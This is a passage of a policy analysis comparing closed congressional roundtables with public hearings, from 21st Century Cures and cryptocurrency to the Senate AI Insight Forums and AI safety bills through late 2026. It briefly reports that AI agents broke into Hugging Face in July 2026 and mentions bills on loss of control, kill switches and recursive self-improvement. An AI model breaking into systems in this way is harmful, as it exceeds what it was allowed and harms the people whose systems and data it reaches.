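On 30 April 2014 Fred Upton, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, launched 21st Century Cures, an initiative to speed up the discovery and approval of new treatments. Of the five cases, theirs is the closest to what Schumer said he was doing, because legislators from both parties set out to listen before drafting a bill. But they used both hearings and roundtables.

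The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What's Next for the #Path2Cures* lists eight hearings and four roundtables in Washington, plus 15 roundtables that members hosted around the country. The committee also published discussion papers and invited suggestions by email. Hearings and roundtables were not always separate. Vote Smart's *Hearing of the Health Subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee* lists one session as both a subcommittee hearing and a roundtable. Federal health secretary Sylvia Burwell and a cancer researcher from Colorado took part.

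Officials had a much larger role than at the AI forums. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, and Janet Woodcock of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) joined the first roundtable on 6 May, as did Ellen Sigal, the founder of the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research. The group's executive director also testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so legislators heard from the same organisation in both formats. In July the committee held a hearing on patients' views, and its *21st Century Cures* (2014) is a full transcript with the witnesses' statements.

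The industry paid close attention to the launch of the 21st Century Cures Initiative. One day later, the law firm Faegre Drinker published a notice titled *Opportunities for Health Industry Following 21st Century Cures Initiative Launch* (2014). In principle, anyone can answer an invitation to send ideas, but drug companies employ people to notice such invitations and patients mostly do not. Patient groups can partly make up for this, although many take money from drug companies.

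In 2015 the committee published a discussion draft of the bill, with a one-page summary, before introducing the bill. Outsiders could see what the committee had taken from a year of meetings and object to particular clauses. Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim, two Harvard physicians who study drug regulation, objected that June in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warning that the bill would let companies win approvals with weaker evidence.

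The House passed its version of the 21st Century Cures Act in July 2015 by 344 votes to 77, but the Senate did not take it up. Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a final text in private. They released the nearly thousand-page text the day after Thanksgiving in 2016, and the House voted on it five days later. President Obama signed it that December. The law authorized $4.8 billion for the NIH over ten years and required the FDA to consider using evidence from outside traditional clinical trials when deciding on new uses for approved drugs.

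Only five senators voted against the 21st Century Cures Act. Two of them, Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, objected that the final deal gave too much to drug companies. The roundtables and hearings may have helped build this large majority, but so did the research money, which legislators of both parties wanted. Even a citizen who had followed all eight hearings would have had less than a week to read what the leaders had added to the final deal.

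### Cryptocurrency: the bill before the listening

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican on the House Financial Services Committee, held a roundtable called "Legislating Certainty for Cryptocurrencies" at the Library of Congress on 25 September 2018. Three other House members joined him, including one Democrat. The roundtable mainly covered initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling new digital tokens. If a token counts as a security, like a share, the seller must follow the strict rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

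Warren Davidson's office counted 48 organisations at the Washington crypto roundtable, which it described as venture capital firms, exchanges, nonprofits, and token and securities companies. The guests included Coinbase, Ripple, Fidelity and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to Bitcoinist's *Financial Giants Gather in D.C. for Crypto Roundtable*. Jerry Brito, who ran the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, moderated. Coin Center's *We briefed Congress on tracking illicit cryptocurrency use* reports that entrepreneurs complained that they did not know when a token is a security. None of these accounts names a consumer or investor-protection group among the guests. Davidson's announcement includes a photograph and a statement of his aims but no transcript, and it does not mention whether the public or press could attend.

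Davidson said the goal was to "listen first, then act". But he had promised a bill that May, and he told guests in his invitation that their input would help to "preempt a heavy-handed regulatory approach". He had also decided what the bill would do, so the guests could influence only its details. An investor who had lost money in a fraudulent coin offering might have asked whether the existing rules were too heavy. Congress was also due to hear about the subject in public three days later, at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on financial innovation, according to Hunton (2018).

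On 20 December Davidson and Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat who had attended the roundtable, introduced the Token Taxonomy Act. It would have excluded certain digital tokens from the legal definition of a security (Proskauer, *A Taxonomy of the Proposed Token Taxonomy Act*) and changed how they are taxed. That session of Congress had two weeks left, and the bill died in committee (LegiScan, *Token Taxonomy Act*, 2018). Davidson reintroduced it in April 2019 (Zarlenga and Cobb, *Congress Weighs In on Cryptocurrency Taxation*, 2019), but it did not become law.

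Congress passed a law in July 2025 on stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise a fixed value such as one dollar, but the larger question from Davidson's roundtable remains open. The House passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act the same month, after public hearings that the House Agriculture Committee's *American Innovation and the Future of Digital Assets* (2026) prints in full. The bill would divide oversight between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of it. Critics say this would let the industry escape scrutiny, which its executives deny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

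Cryptocurrency executives kept meeting lawmakers privately while the hearings went on. In October 2025 about a dozen of them spent almost three hours with senior members of both parties, including Schumer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Leaders Hit Capitol Hill to Push Market Structure Bill* (2025). These meetings did not win the bill enough Democratic votes. Many Democrats wanted limits on President Trump's cryptocurrency businesses. One proposal, from a Republican and a Democrat, would have barred elected federal officials from issuing digital assets and required them to sell related interests or put those interests in a blind trust. Five days before the vote, the White House had not replied to the proposal, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026).

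On 15 September 2026 a Senate motion to take up the CLARITY Act failed by 49 votes to 50, when it needed 60 to pass. Cynthia Lummis, a sponsor of the effort, later said Democrats had voted against safeguards for customers' money, although the vote was only on whether to start debate (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). The bill was still pending in mid-November, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Senate that Democrats control.

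The cryptocurrency industry has had friendly private meetings for eight years without getting the main law it wants. The conflict over the president's businesses was public, and the industry's executives could not settle it for him.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Who convened | Who attended | What the public could see | What came out | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975–78 | Scientists, with NIH money; later Congress, the NIH and Cambridge's council | About 150 invited guests at Asilomar, nearly all biologists; a wider range at the hearings | Press reports once Asilomar ended; hearings on the record | NIH guidelines and a Cambridge ordinance; no federal statute | Science for the People; a few scientists who thought the rules too strict |
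| Digital copyright, 1993–98 | The Clinton administration, then members of Congress | Entertainment, telephone and internet companies, libraries, device makers | Hearings and official reports, but not the bargaining | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, 1998 | Libraries, universities and device makers; Litman, on behalf of absent users |
| Face recognition, 2014–16 | Commerce Department | Anyone who wished; industry and nine consumer and privacy groups, until the groups left | The meetings themselves | Voluntary best practices | The groups that left |
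| Medical innovation, 2014–16 | House committee leaders of both parties | Officials, researchers, patient groups, industry | Hearings, papers and a draft bill, but not the final negotiation | 21st Century Cures Act, 2016 | Some physicians and five senators |
| Cryptocurrency, 2018–26 | One House member, with three colleagues; later committees and party leaders | 48 organisations in 2018, mostly from finance and cryptocurrency | An announcement in 2018; hearings in 2025 | A failed bill, a stablecoin law, and a wider bill stuck in the Senate | Mostly Democrats, from 2025 |

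Five cases are enough to disprove a universal rule. The face recognition talks were open, but one side left, so open meetings do not guarantee balance. Sixteen reporters sat through Asilomar, so private sessions do not have to leave outsiders uninformed. Public hearings can also come before a major law, as they did for medical innovation.

This section covers well-known cases, so it cannot show how often any of this happens. People tend to remember a meeting when it led to an important law or a loud quarrel. A private roundtable that changed nobody's mind, or that quietly killed a good bill, would be much harder to find, so such cases are probably missing here.

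These cases are even weaker evidence about causes. Both of the large federal laws in the table followed private bargaining, but both also followed public hearings and offered something valuable to well-organised industries, so private bargaining may not be why they passed. Cryptocurrency also had private meetings, hearings and an eager industry, but its main bill still has not passed. Other differences between the cases could explain the results at least as well as the format, such as whether Congress was ready to act if the talks failed, how much money was on offer and whether the president had a personal stake.

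A researcher could do better by listing every new technology on which Congress held a hearing over several decades, including the forgotten ones, and recording which also had private sessions. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because legislators may choose private talks when a subject is already difficult to agree on. Bills discussed in private could then fail more often even if the privacy had helped them.

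## Did the forums or the hearings lead to laws?

By early December 2026, three years after the last AI Insight Forum, Congress had not passed a general law regulating AI companies. The forums led to proposals in the Senate AI roadmap, and the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings led to a proposed framework by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Congress had enacted pieces of the roadmap, mostly about defence, and one widely supported law on fake intimate images. It is hard to show that either the forums or the hearings caused Congress to pass any of these measures.

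### The Senate AI roadmap

The four hosts published the roadmap on 15 May 2024, five months after the last forum. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight topics for the roadmap, which match the second to ninth forums almost exactly. The hosts mostly "encouraged" Senate committees to consider legislating, as Schumer had promised they would, and wrote no bills themselves. The committees therefore share responsibility for any failure to legislate.

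The hosts' most precise recommendation was that the government work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in 2018. The National Science Foundation, which funds research in nearly every science, has a total budget of about $9 billion a year.

Their recommendations on rules were vaguer. They supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and asked committees to work out when companies should have to test powerful models before releasing them. They also wanted committees to look at election deepfakes, the copying of people's voices and likenesses, and intimate images shared without consent. They recommended that Congress fund the National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power that normally only large companies can afford.

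A coalition of advocacy groups, including the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech, answered with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They thought the hosts had offered the industry money and promised everyone else further discussion. They wanted limits on data collection, protection for workers, action against the market power of the largest firms, and a requirement that companies show their products are safe. Hickok and Rotenberg made a similar complaint in 2026, adding that the roadmap mentions data centres only once.

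The complaint about rules is fair, but the hosts might well have written the same document after nine public sessions. Many of the guests' written statements to the hosts asked for the same things as the critics. The hosts were also two Democrats and two Republicans trying to list what they agreed on, and a group like that will drop anything one side dislikes.

### What became of the recommendations

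On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections. One would have banned deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, and another would have required a notice on political advertisements made with AI. The third, which drew no opposition, would have produced guidance for election offices.

On 31 July, Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the committee, asked the Senate to pass the first two bills by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected.

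The Senate Commerce Committee approved a larger batch of AI bills the same day. The CREATE AI Act, whose sponsors included three of the forums' hosts, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, would have put the research resource into law. Another bill would have given the government's new AI Safety Institute a legal basis. A bill by John Thune and Klobuchar would have required companies to assess the risks of their most consequential systems and report on them. None of these bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

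The table compares the main recommendations with what Congress had done by December 2026.

| Recommendation in the roadmap | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| At least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence | Funded AI research at several agencies, but nowhere near this level |
| A permanent National AI Research Resource | A bill cleared committee in 2024 and died |
| Action on AI in elections | Three bills cleared committee in 2024 and died |
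| A comprehensive privacy law | None enacted |
| Rules on when to test powerful models before release | Several bills, none enacted |
| Action on intimate images shared without consent | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 |
| More use of AI in defence, with safeguards | Provisions in the annual defence acts |

AI funding and defence measures fared better than AI rules because Congress must pass spending and defence bills every year. The Congressional Research Service found that fewer than 30 of the hundreds of AI bills introduced since 2017 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence bills. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists the 2026 defence act as the main AI measure that Congress completed that month, and predicts that it will significantly affect how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI.

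Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the following month the House passed a package that would maintain or raise the main science agencies' budgets, with explicit support for AI research, standards and shared research infrastructure. The package is in line with the roadmap. But lawmakers were mainly rejecting cuts proposed by the Trump administration, and they would probably have defended these agencies even without the forums.

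### The framework that came out of the hearings

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, five days before the first forum. Under it, a new independent body would license companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models or use AI for risky purposes such as face recognition. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not use Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as a defense. The framework also covered exports to rival countries, disclosure to users and the protection of children.

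A reader can trace the licensing idea in the public record. Sam Altman and Gary Marcus both proposed some form of licensing at the subcommittee's first hearing, in May 2023, and the two senators adopted it four months later. Altman's testimony has since counted against him, because in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous.

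The framework never became law. Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced the Section 230 part as a separate bill, and in December 2023 Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

In September 2025 the two senators tried again with a narrower bill, which has no licensing body. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems and assess the chance of serious incidents, including loss of control. Almost a year later they were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, and wrote in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

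So the hearings, like the forums, produced ideas that stalled. The hearings were better at turning testimony into specific proposals, perhaps because the senators who ran them could write bills on the same subject. Another public hearing, on AI transparency in September 2023, may also have led to a proposal. Its chair, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, introduced a bill the next year to create voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems. It was one of the bills that cleared the Commerce Committee and then died.

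### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The clearest success is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Digital-rights groups objected that platforms would also remove lawful material because they would not have time to check.

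The law began with the case of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old constituent of Cruz's in Texas. A classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her, and her family struggled for months to get them off Snapchat until Cruz's office stepped in. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and Berry testified about a week later at a hearing Cruz held in Dallas.

The senators already had their bill when the hearing took place, and the hearing helped to publicise it. Supporters later publicised it with an open roundtable at the Capitol in March 2025, where Melania Trump met teenage victims with the press present. The forums' hosts had recommended action on such images a month before Cruz's bill, but Cruz was not one of the hosts, and the recommendation was one of dozens.

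The Senate passed the bill without objection in December 2024, but the House did not take it up in time. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2.

A bill this popular is weak evidence about the two formats. It dealt with an obvious wrong, victims were willing to speak in public, and large technology companies supported it. A bill regulating how AI developers build their products has none of these advantages.

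### The House's task force

In February 2024, House leaders appointed a task force of 24 members, half from each party, chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The task force held both hearings and roundtables. Its report that December had 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to the Congressional Research Service.

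The members advised Congress to ask first whether a problem is "truly new for AI", to avoid duplicating existing law. They also preferred to leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee each industry. Like the forums' hosts, they proposed many modest steps and no general regulator.

Five months later the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who helped lead the opposition, said Congress had proved that it "cannot legislate on emerging technology" and so should not stop the states from protecting children (Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*).

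The task force may have influenced later bills through its members. Obernolte has since written a bill on advanced AI with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lieu has written one with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Ten months of studying the subject together could plausibly have helped them, although both have computer science degrees and were already interested in it.

### California's expert group

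The best example of an expert group shaping a law comes from California. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would have required developers to test their largest models before release and allowed the state attorney general to sue over catastrophic harms.

Newsom then asked three academics to lead a working group on advanced AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group wrote its report in private, but it published a draft in March 2025, invited public comments, and issued the final version in June. This is close to what Jane Mansbridge calls transparency in rationale, since outsiders saw the group's reasoning but not its discussions.

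The group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that developers report serious incidents. Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing project. In July he expanded it to follow the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

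SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and normally to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, which the experts and Wiener had wanted.

The same senator thus had one bill fail before the expert report and another become law after it, under the same governor. But SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, and Newsom might have signed a milder bill without any report. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office, so they didn't need Republican votes. The expert group also had a legislator waiting for its conclusions, whereas the U.S. senators who hosted the forums handed theirs to a dozen committees six months before an election.

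Other states were also increasingly regulating AI in June 2026, six months after Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The talks of September 2026

Congress came under more pressure in September 2026 than at any time since the forums. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning publicly about the dangers of the companies' products. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, by then the majority leader, had been working privately on a bill. It built on one that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in 2024, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

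The negotiators had not released a text, but reporters learned much of its content. The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was doing so (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The proposed law would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

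The talks soon stalled. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 16 September, the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

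Several rival bills were in play at the same time:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Position at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws | Text unreleased, talks stalled |
| Mark Warner and Brian Schatz | Create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards | Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor |
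| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Sponsors asking for a vote |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, override state laws on AI development for three years | No House action expected before the election |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a kill switch, let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | No House action expected before the election |

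Much of the disagreement was over state law. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to displace stronger state ones. Cruz thought any federal standard had to deal with what he called the "patchwork" of state laws.

The Democrats were also divided among themselves. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described one group that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation.

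Republicans had less reason to hurry. Trump had called the danger a "hoax", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could "self-police". Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch on 15 September had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

### The White House meeting and Warner's bill

On 29 September, the day the talks officially stalled, Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and other executives. Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House published afterward.

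Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes the central principle of the tech firms' accord on AI development, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord also lists specific steps and says it may make sense to turn them into law "over time". According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump said the accord would include internal and external reviews of the technology. When reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

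This private meeting produced a signed text in one day, while the forums' hosts took eight months to produce a list of suggestions. The meeting was quick because the text required so little. No legislature had to approve it, the companies promised only to regulate themselves, and nobody else in the room had an interest in asking for more. The public can read the text the executives signed but cannot see whether anyone proposed something stricter.

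That same day Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill so new that it had no number. It would set up an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. Developers of the most advanced models would have to:

- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

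Warner said he had "not talked to a single member" of either party who thought Congress did not need to act. Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would really restrain themselves. The request failed when Cruz objected. He thought the board and the Commerce Department would have too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".

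Cruz also told the Senate that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He was apparently objecting to a one-party bill, since he added that both sides must be involved. But his own bill was an unpublished draft he had been negotiating in private. His objection to haste was stronger, because no committee had marked up Warner's bill.

At least four times, a single senator's objection has blocked an attempt to pass legislation by unanimous consent. This happened to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in 2023, the election bills in 2024, and both Warner's bill and John Kennedy's kill-switch bill in September 2026. These defeats do not show how many senators supported the bills. Sponsors keep trying this method even though it works only when no senator objects, as was the case with the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

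### Since the election

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers, starting in January 2027. AI has become an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer. In a letter to Hickenlooper, Van Hollen promised to bring bipartisan AI bills to the floor, require independent evaluation of the leading companies, make developers liable for the risks they create and set up a joint committee on AI (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the technology.

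A spokesperson for Schumer replied that the senator had spent months working with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda so that they could start in January. This involves the chairs, who control markups, from the beginning, whereas in 2024 the chairs received recommendations that four other senators had written.

Hickenlooper had told both men in a letter on 19 November that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted the next leader to have a first-day plan covering outside evaluation of AI systems and threats from cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also wanted senators to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors.

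His letter says that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. They would still need some Republicans, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that House members of both parties are starting a caucus on AI safety. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress will act, arguing that technology executives fund politicians and write the rules for themselves.

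### Why the format is hard to credit or blame

Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the closed-door format for the failure of the bills that followed, while Schumer blames Senate Republicans. The record is consistent with both explanations, but nearly all bills fail, so these might have failed without either cause.

Congress passed 274 laws in 2023 and 2024, from more than 15,000 bills. The true success rate is higher, because some bills pass as parts of others, but it is still low, so a bill's failure is weak evidence about whether the forums or hearings before it were effective.

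Suppose, for example, that the roadmap gave rise to ten substantial bills, and that each had a 3 percent chance of becoming law anyway. If the forums made no difference, the chance that all ten would fail is

0.97¹⁰ = 73.7 percent.

If the forums doubled each bill's chance to 6 percent, it is

0.94¹⁰ = 53.9 percent.

If someone began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely, then after all ten bills failed they would still put the chance that the forums had doubled the odds at 53.9 / (53.9 + 73.7), or 42 percent. The bills' fates are also linked, because a hostile president or a busy Senate calendar can stop all of them together, so ten failures are even weaker evidence than they would be if the bills were independent.

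Party control also changed. When the hosts published the roadmap, Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, and the committees had about seven months to act. In January 2025 Republicans took over both, Schumer lost control of the Senate's calendar, and the new president opposed most regulation of AI. The election would have affected a roadmap written entirely in public in the same way.

Comparing subjects doesn't separate the effects of hearings and private sessions either, because Congress held both on elections, copyright, privacy and catastrophic risk. Some effects may also take years to appear. In September 2026, negotiators were still building on Thune and Klobuchar's earlier bill. If Congress passes some version of it in 2027, supporters of the forums and of the hearings could both claim credit, but the law could also be a response to the agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

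A crisis may do more than forums or hearings to produce laws. Solender points out that the two parties now cooperate on large bills mostly after a shock, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws that followed the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Schatz made a similar assumption when he said the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election. But the break-in at Hugging Face had not led to a law by December, so a shock does not guarantee one.

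### Research on secrecy and compromise

Political scientists have studied a related question, whether members of Congress reach agreement more easily in private. Sarah Binder and Frances Lee argue in *Making Deals in Congress* (2013) that they do. In public, members have to defend their party's position and cannot safely offer concessions. Private talks let them explore packages in which each side yields on what it cares about less, without revealing any concession until the whole deal is ready. Binder and Lee accept that this has drawbacks for the public, but think openness often makes deals harder to reach.

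Republicans such as Cruz want one national rule for AI in place of many state laws, and Democrats such as Cantwell want strict federal standards with independent testing. A package could include both. Any senator who proposed that trade in public would risk an attack from their own side, so Binder and Lee's argument supports holding such talks privately.

But Cruz and Klobuchar did talk privately, and got stuck. Privacy removes one obstacle to a deal but doesn't give anyone a reason to make one. Binder and Lee also stress the value of deadlines and penalties for failing to agree, such as a government shutdown when funding runs out. Congress faces no automatic penalty if it fails to pass an AI law. The closest thing is the growing number of state laws, which AI companies dislike much more than the Democrats do.

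Binder and Lee's argument also concerns bargaining among members. At the first forum most senators could not speak, and Elizabeth Warren complained that she learned nothing about her colleagues' views. The forums therefore lacked the kind of private conversation that they think useful. The four hosts' meetings, where they settled what to put in the roadmap, were closer to this.

James Curry and Frances Lee found in *What Is Regular Order Worth?* (2020) that important laws party leaders had negotiated more informally did not pass Congress with noticeably more partisan votes than those that had gone through the traditional committee stages. They were testing the hope, held by defenders of open committee work, that a return to hearings, markups and floor amendments, known as "regular order", would make Congress less partisan. They also interviewed long-serving members and senior staff, many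 of whom said that informal, leader-run negotiation helped them to reach agreement, partly because it kept outside pressure away.

Bills that went through regular order and bills negotiated informally had similar results, which weakens the argument that more public hearings would have won Republican votes for Schumer's bills. The similarity also gives little support to the forums, since a bill's route seems to matter less than whether enough members of both parties want it. But leaders choose the route for each bill, and may save informal negotiation for bills that regular order could not have passed. If so, the similar results could hide a benefit of privacy.

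Jeffrey Harden and Justin Kirkland's comparison of state legislatures does more to separate the effect of openness from the choices of party leaders. Every American state has a law requiring public bodies to meet in the open, but some legislatures have exempted themselves, and some have gained or lost an exemption over the years. Harden and Kirkland used these differences in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (2021) and found that open-meeting rules had negligible effects on compromise. In a later book, *The Illusion of Accountability* (2022), they found little sign that open meetings made legislators more accountable to voters.

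If these results hold for Congress, both sides have overstated their case. Opening the forums probably would not have stopped a deal or created enough public pressure to force one. But state legislatures are an imperfect guide to Congress. One party often controls the whole state government, as in California, so legislators there have less need for the cross-party bargains that privacy is supposed to protect. Harden and Kirkland also measured the effect of opening only official meetings, which is a smaller change than making all of a legislature's conversations public, because two senators can still work on a draft by telephone.

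## How can private sessions and public hearings be combined?

A convener can decide separately whom to invite, whether to keep a record and when to publish it, so a session can be held in private and its record published later. The Senate AI Working Group, which hosted the AI Insight Forums, wrote in its *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* that the forums were meant to complement the usual work of committees.

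### What to publish, and when

The easiest method is to publish the guest list and the guests' written statements. Outsiders can then see who met with the senators and dispute what those guests asked for. The forums' hosts published lists for all nine sessions and statements for eight, with little drawback except criticism of the lists. But the statements don't show what was said in the discussion. They would be more useful if hosts posted them a week before the session, because uninvited groups would then have time to send senators a rebuttal.

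A summary without names shows outsiders the arguments and spares speakers the risk of being quoted. But readers cannot discount a claim according to who made it, and the convener who writes the summary can leave out awkward parts, as the hosts did with the dissent at the ninth forum. Labelling each remark by type of speaker would help with the first problem, but in a small group the label can identify the speaker. The ninth forum had only one union representative, Matthew Biggs, so the label "union" would have identified him. The second problem is easier to solve, because guests could read the summary before publication and add a dissenting paragraph.

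A delayed transcript eventually gives the public everything that was said, but it does not restore all the candour of a private session. At the Federal Reserve, newcomers asked fewer questions even though publication was five years away. With the same delay, a transcript of the first forum would appear in September 2028, after two-thirds of the Senate's seats had come up for election and long after the models under discussion had fallen out of use. Publishing when a committee schedules a markup on the subject might work better. Speakers would have some months of privacy, and outsiders could catch errors before Congress wrote them into law.

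A committee can publish a report and put any secrets in a classified annex for members with access. Congress's intelligence committees do this with the annual bill that authorises spending by the spy agencies. An annex would partly meet a request that Hickok and Rotenberg helped to make in 2023, that any risks senators had found in AI systems be "recorded and made public". But the officials who classify documents decide what counts as secret, and they tend to be cautious. After the two intelligence committees investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government withheld 28 pages of their report, about possible Saudi links to the hijackers, until 2016.

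### Whom to invite, and what they own

Publishing a discussion does little for people who were not invited to it. A rule that sets the mix of guests before anyone draws up the invitation list can help. In June 2023, the month Schumer announced the forums, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties proposed a bill to create a 20-member national commission on AI. Its members would have come from computing, civil society, industry, labour and government, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023). Congress did not pass the bill.

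Quotas limit a convener's freedom to pick the best-informed person, and they do not control who does most of the talking. Someone also has to decide which category each guest belongs in, which was hard with Eric Schmidt, who chaired a think tank and had run Google.

Disclosure of financial interests deals with that last difficulty. The House already requires witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and foreign payments, but a useful form for AI sessions would also cover shares, consulting fees and research money from technology companies. Disclosure would matter most for forecasts, because a senator who knew which guests had invested in AI could take that into account when those guests put the chance of catastrophe at zero. Some guests would stay away to avoid publishing their holdings. The form would also miss campaigners, who may be firmly committed to one policy without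 having money at stake.

### Meeting twice

Legislators can also hold a private session and then a public hearing on the same questions. A company that told senators privately that a rule was unworkable would then have to defend the claim in front of its critics or drop it. The 21st Century Cures initiative and the 9/11 Commission both used private and public meetings, though neither did so mainly to expose differences between what people said in each.

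Martin Heinrich, one of the forums' hosts, came fairly close to combining the two in 2024. On 4 June, three weeks after the Senate AI roadmap appeared, he chaired a public hearing of the Joint Economic Committee, whose members come from both chambers. *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth* (Miller, 2024) lists four expert witnesses, including Adam Thierer, whose views had reached Hickenlooper's 2023 hearing only in a letter. The hearing was about economic growth and better government, including the use of AI for administrative work in health care, so it did little to test what guests had told senators behind closed doors.

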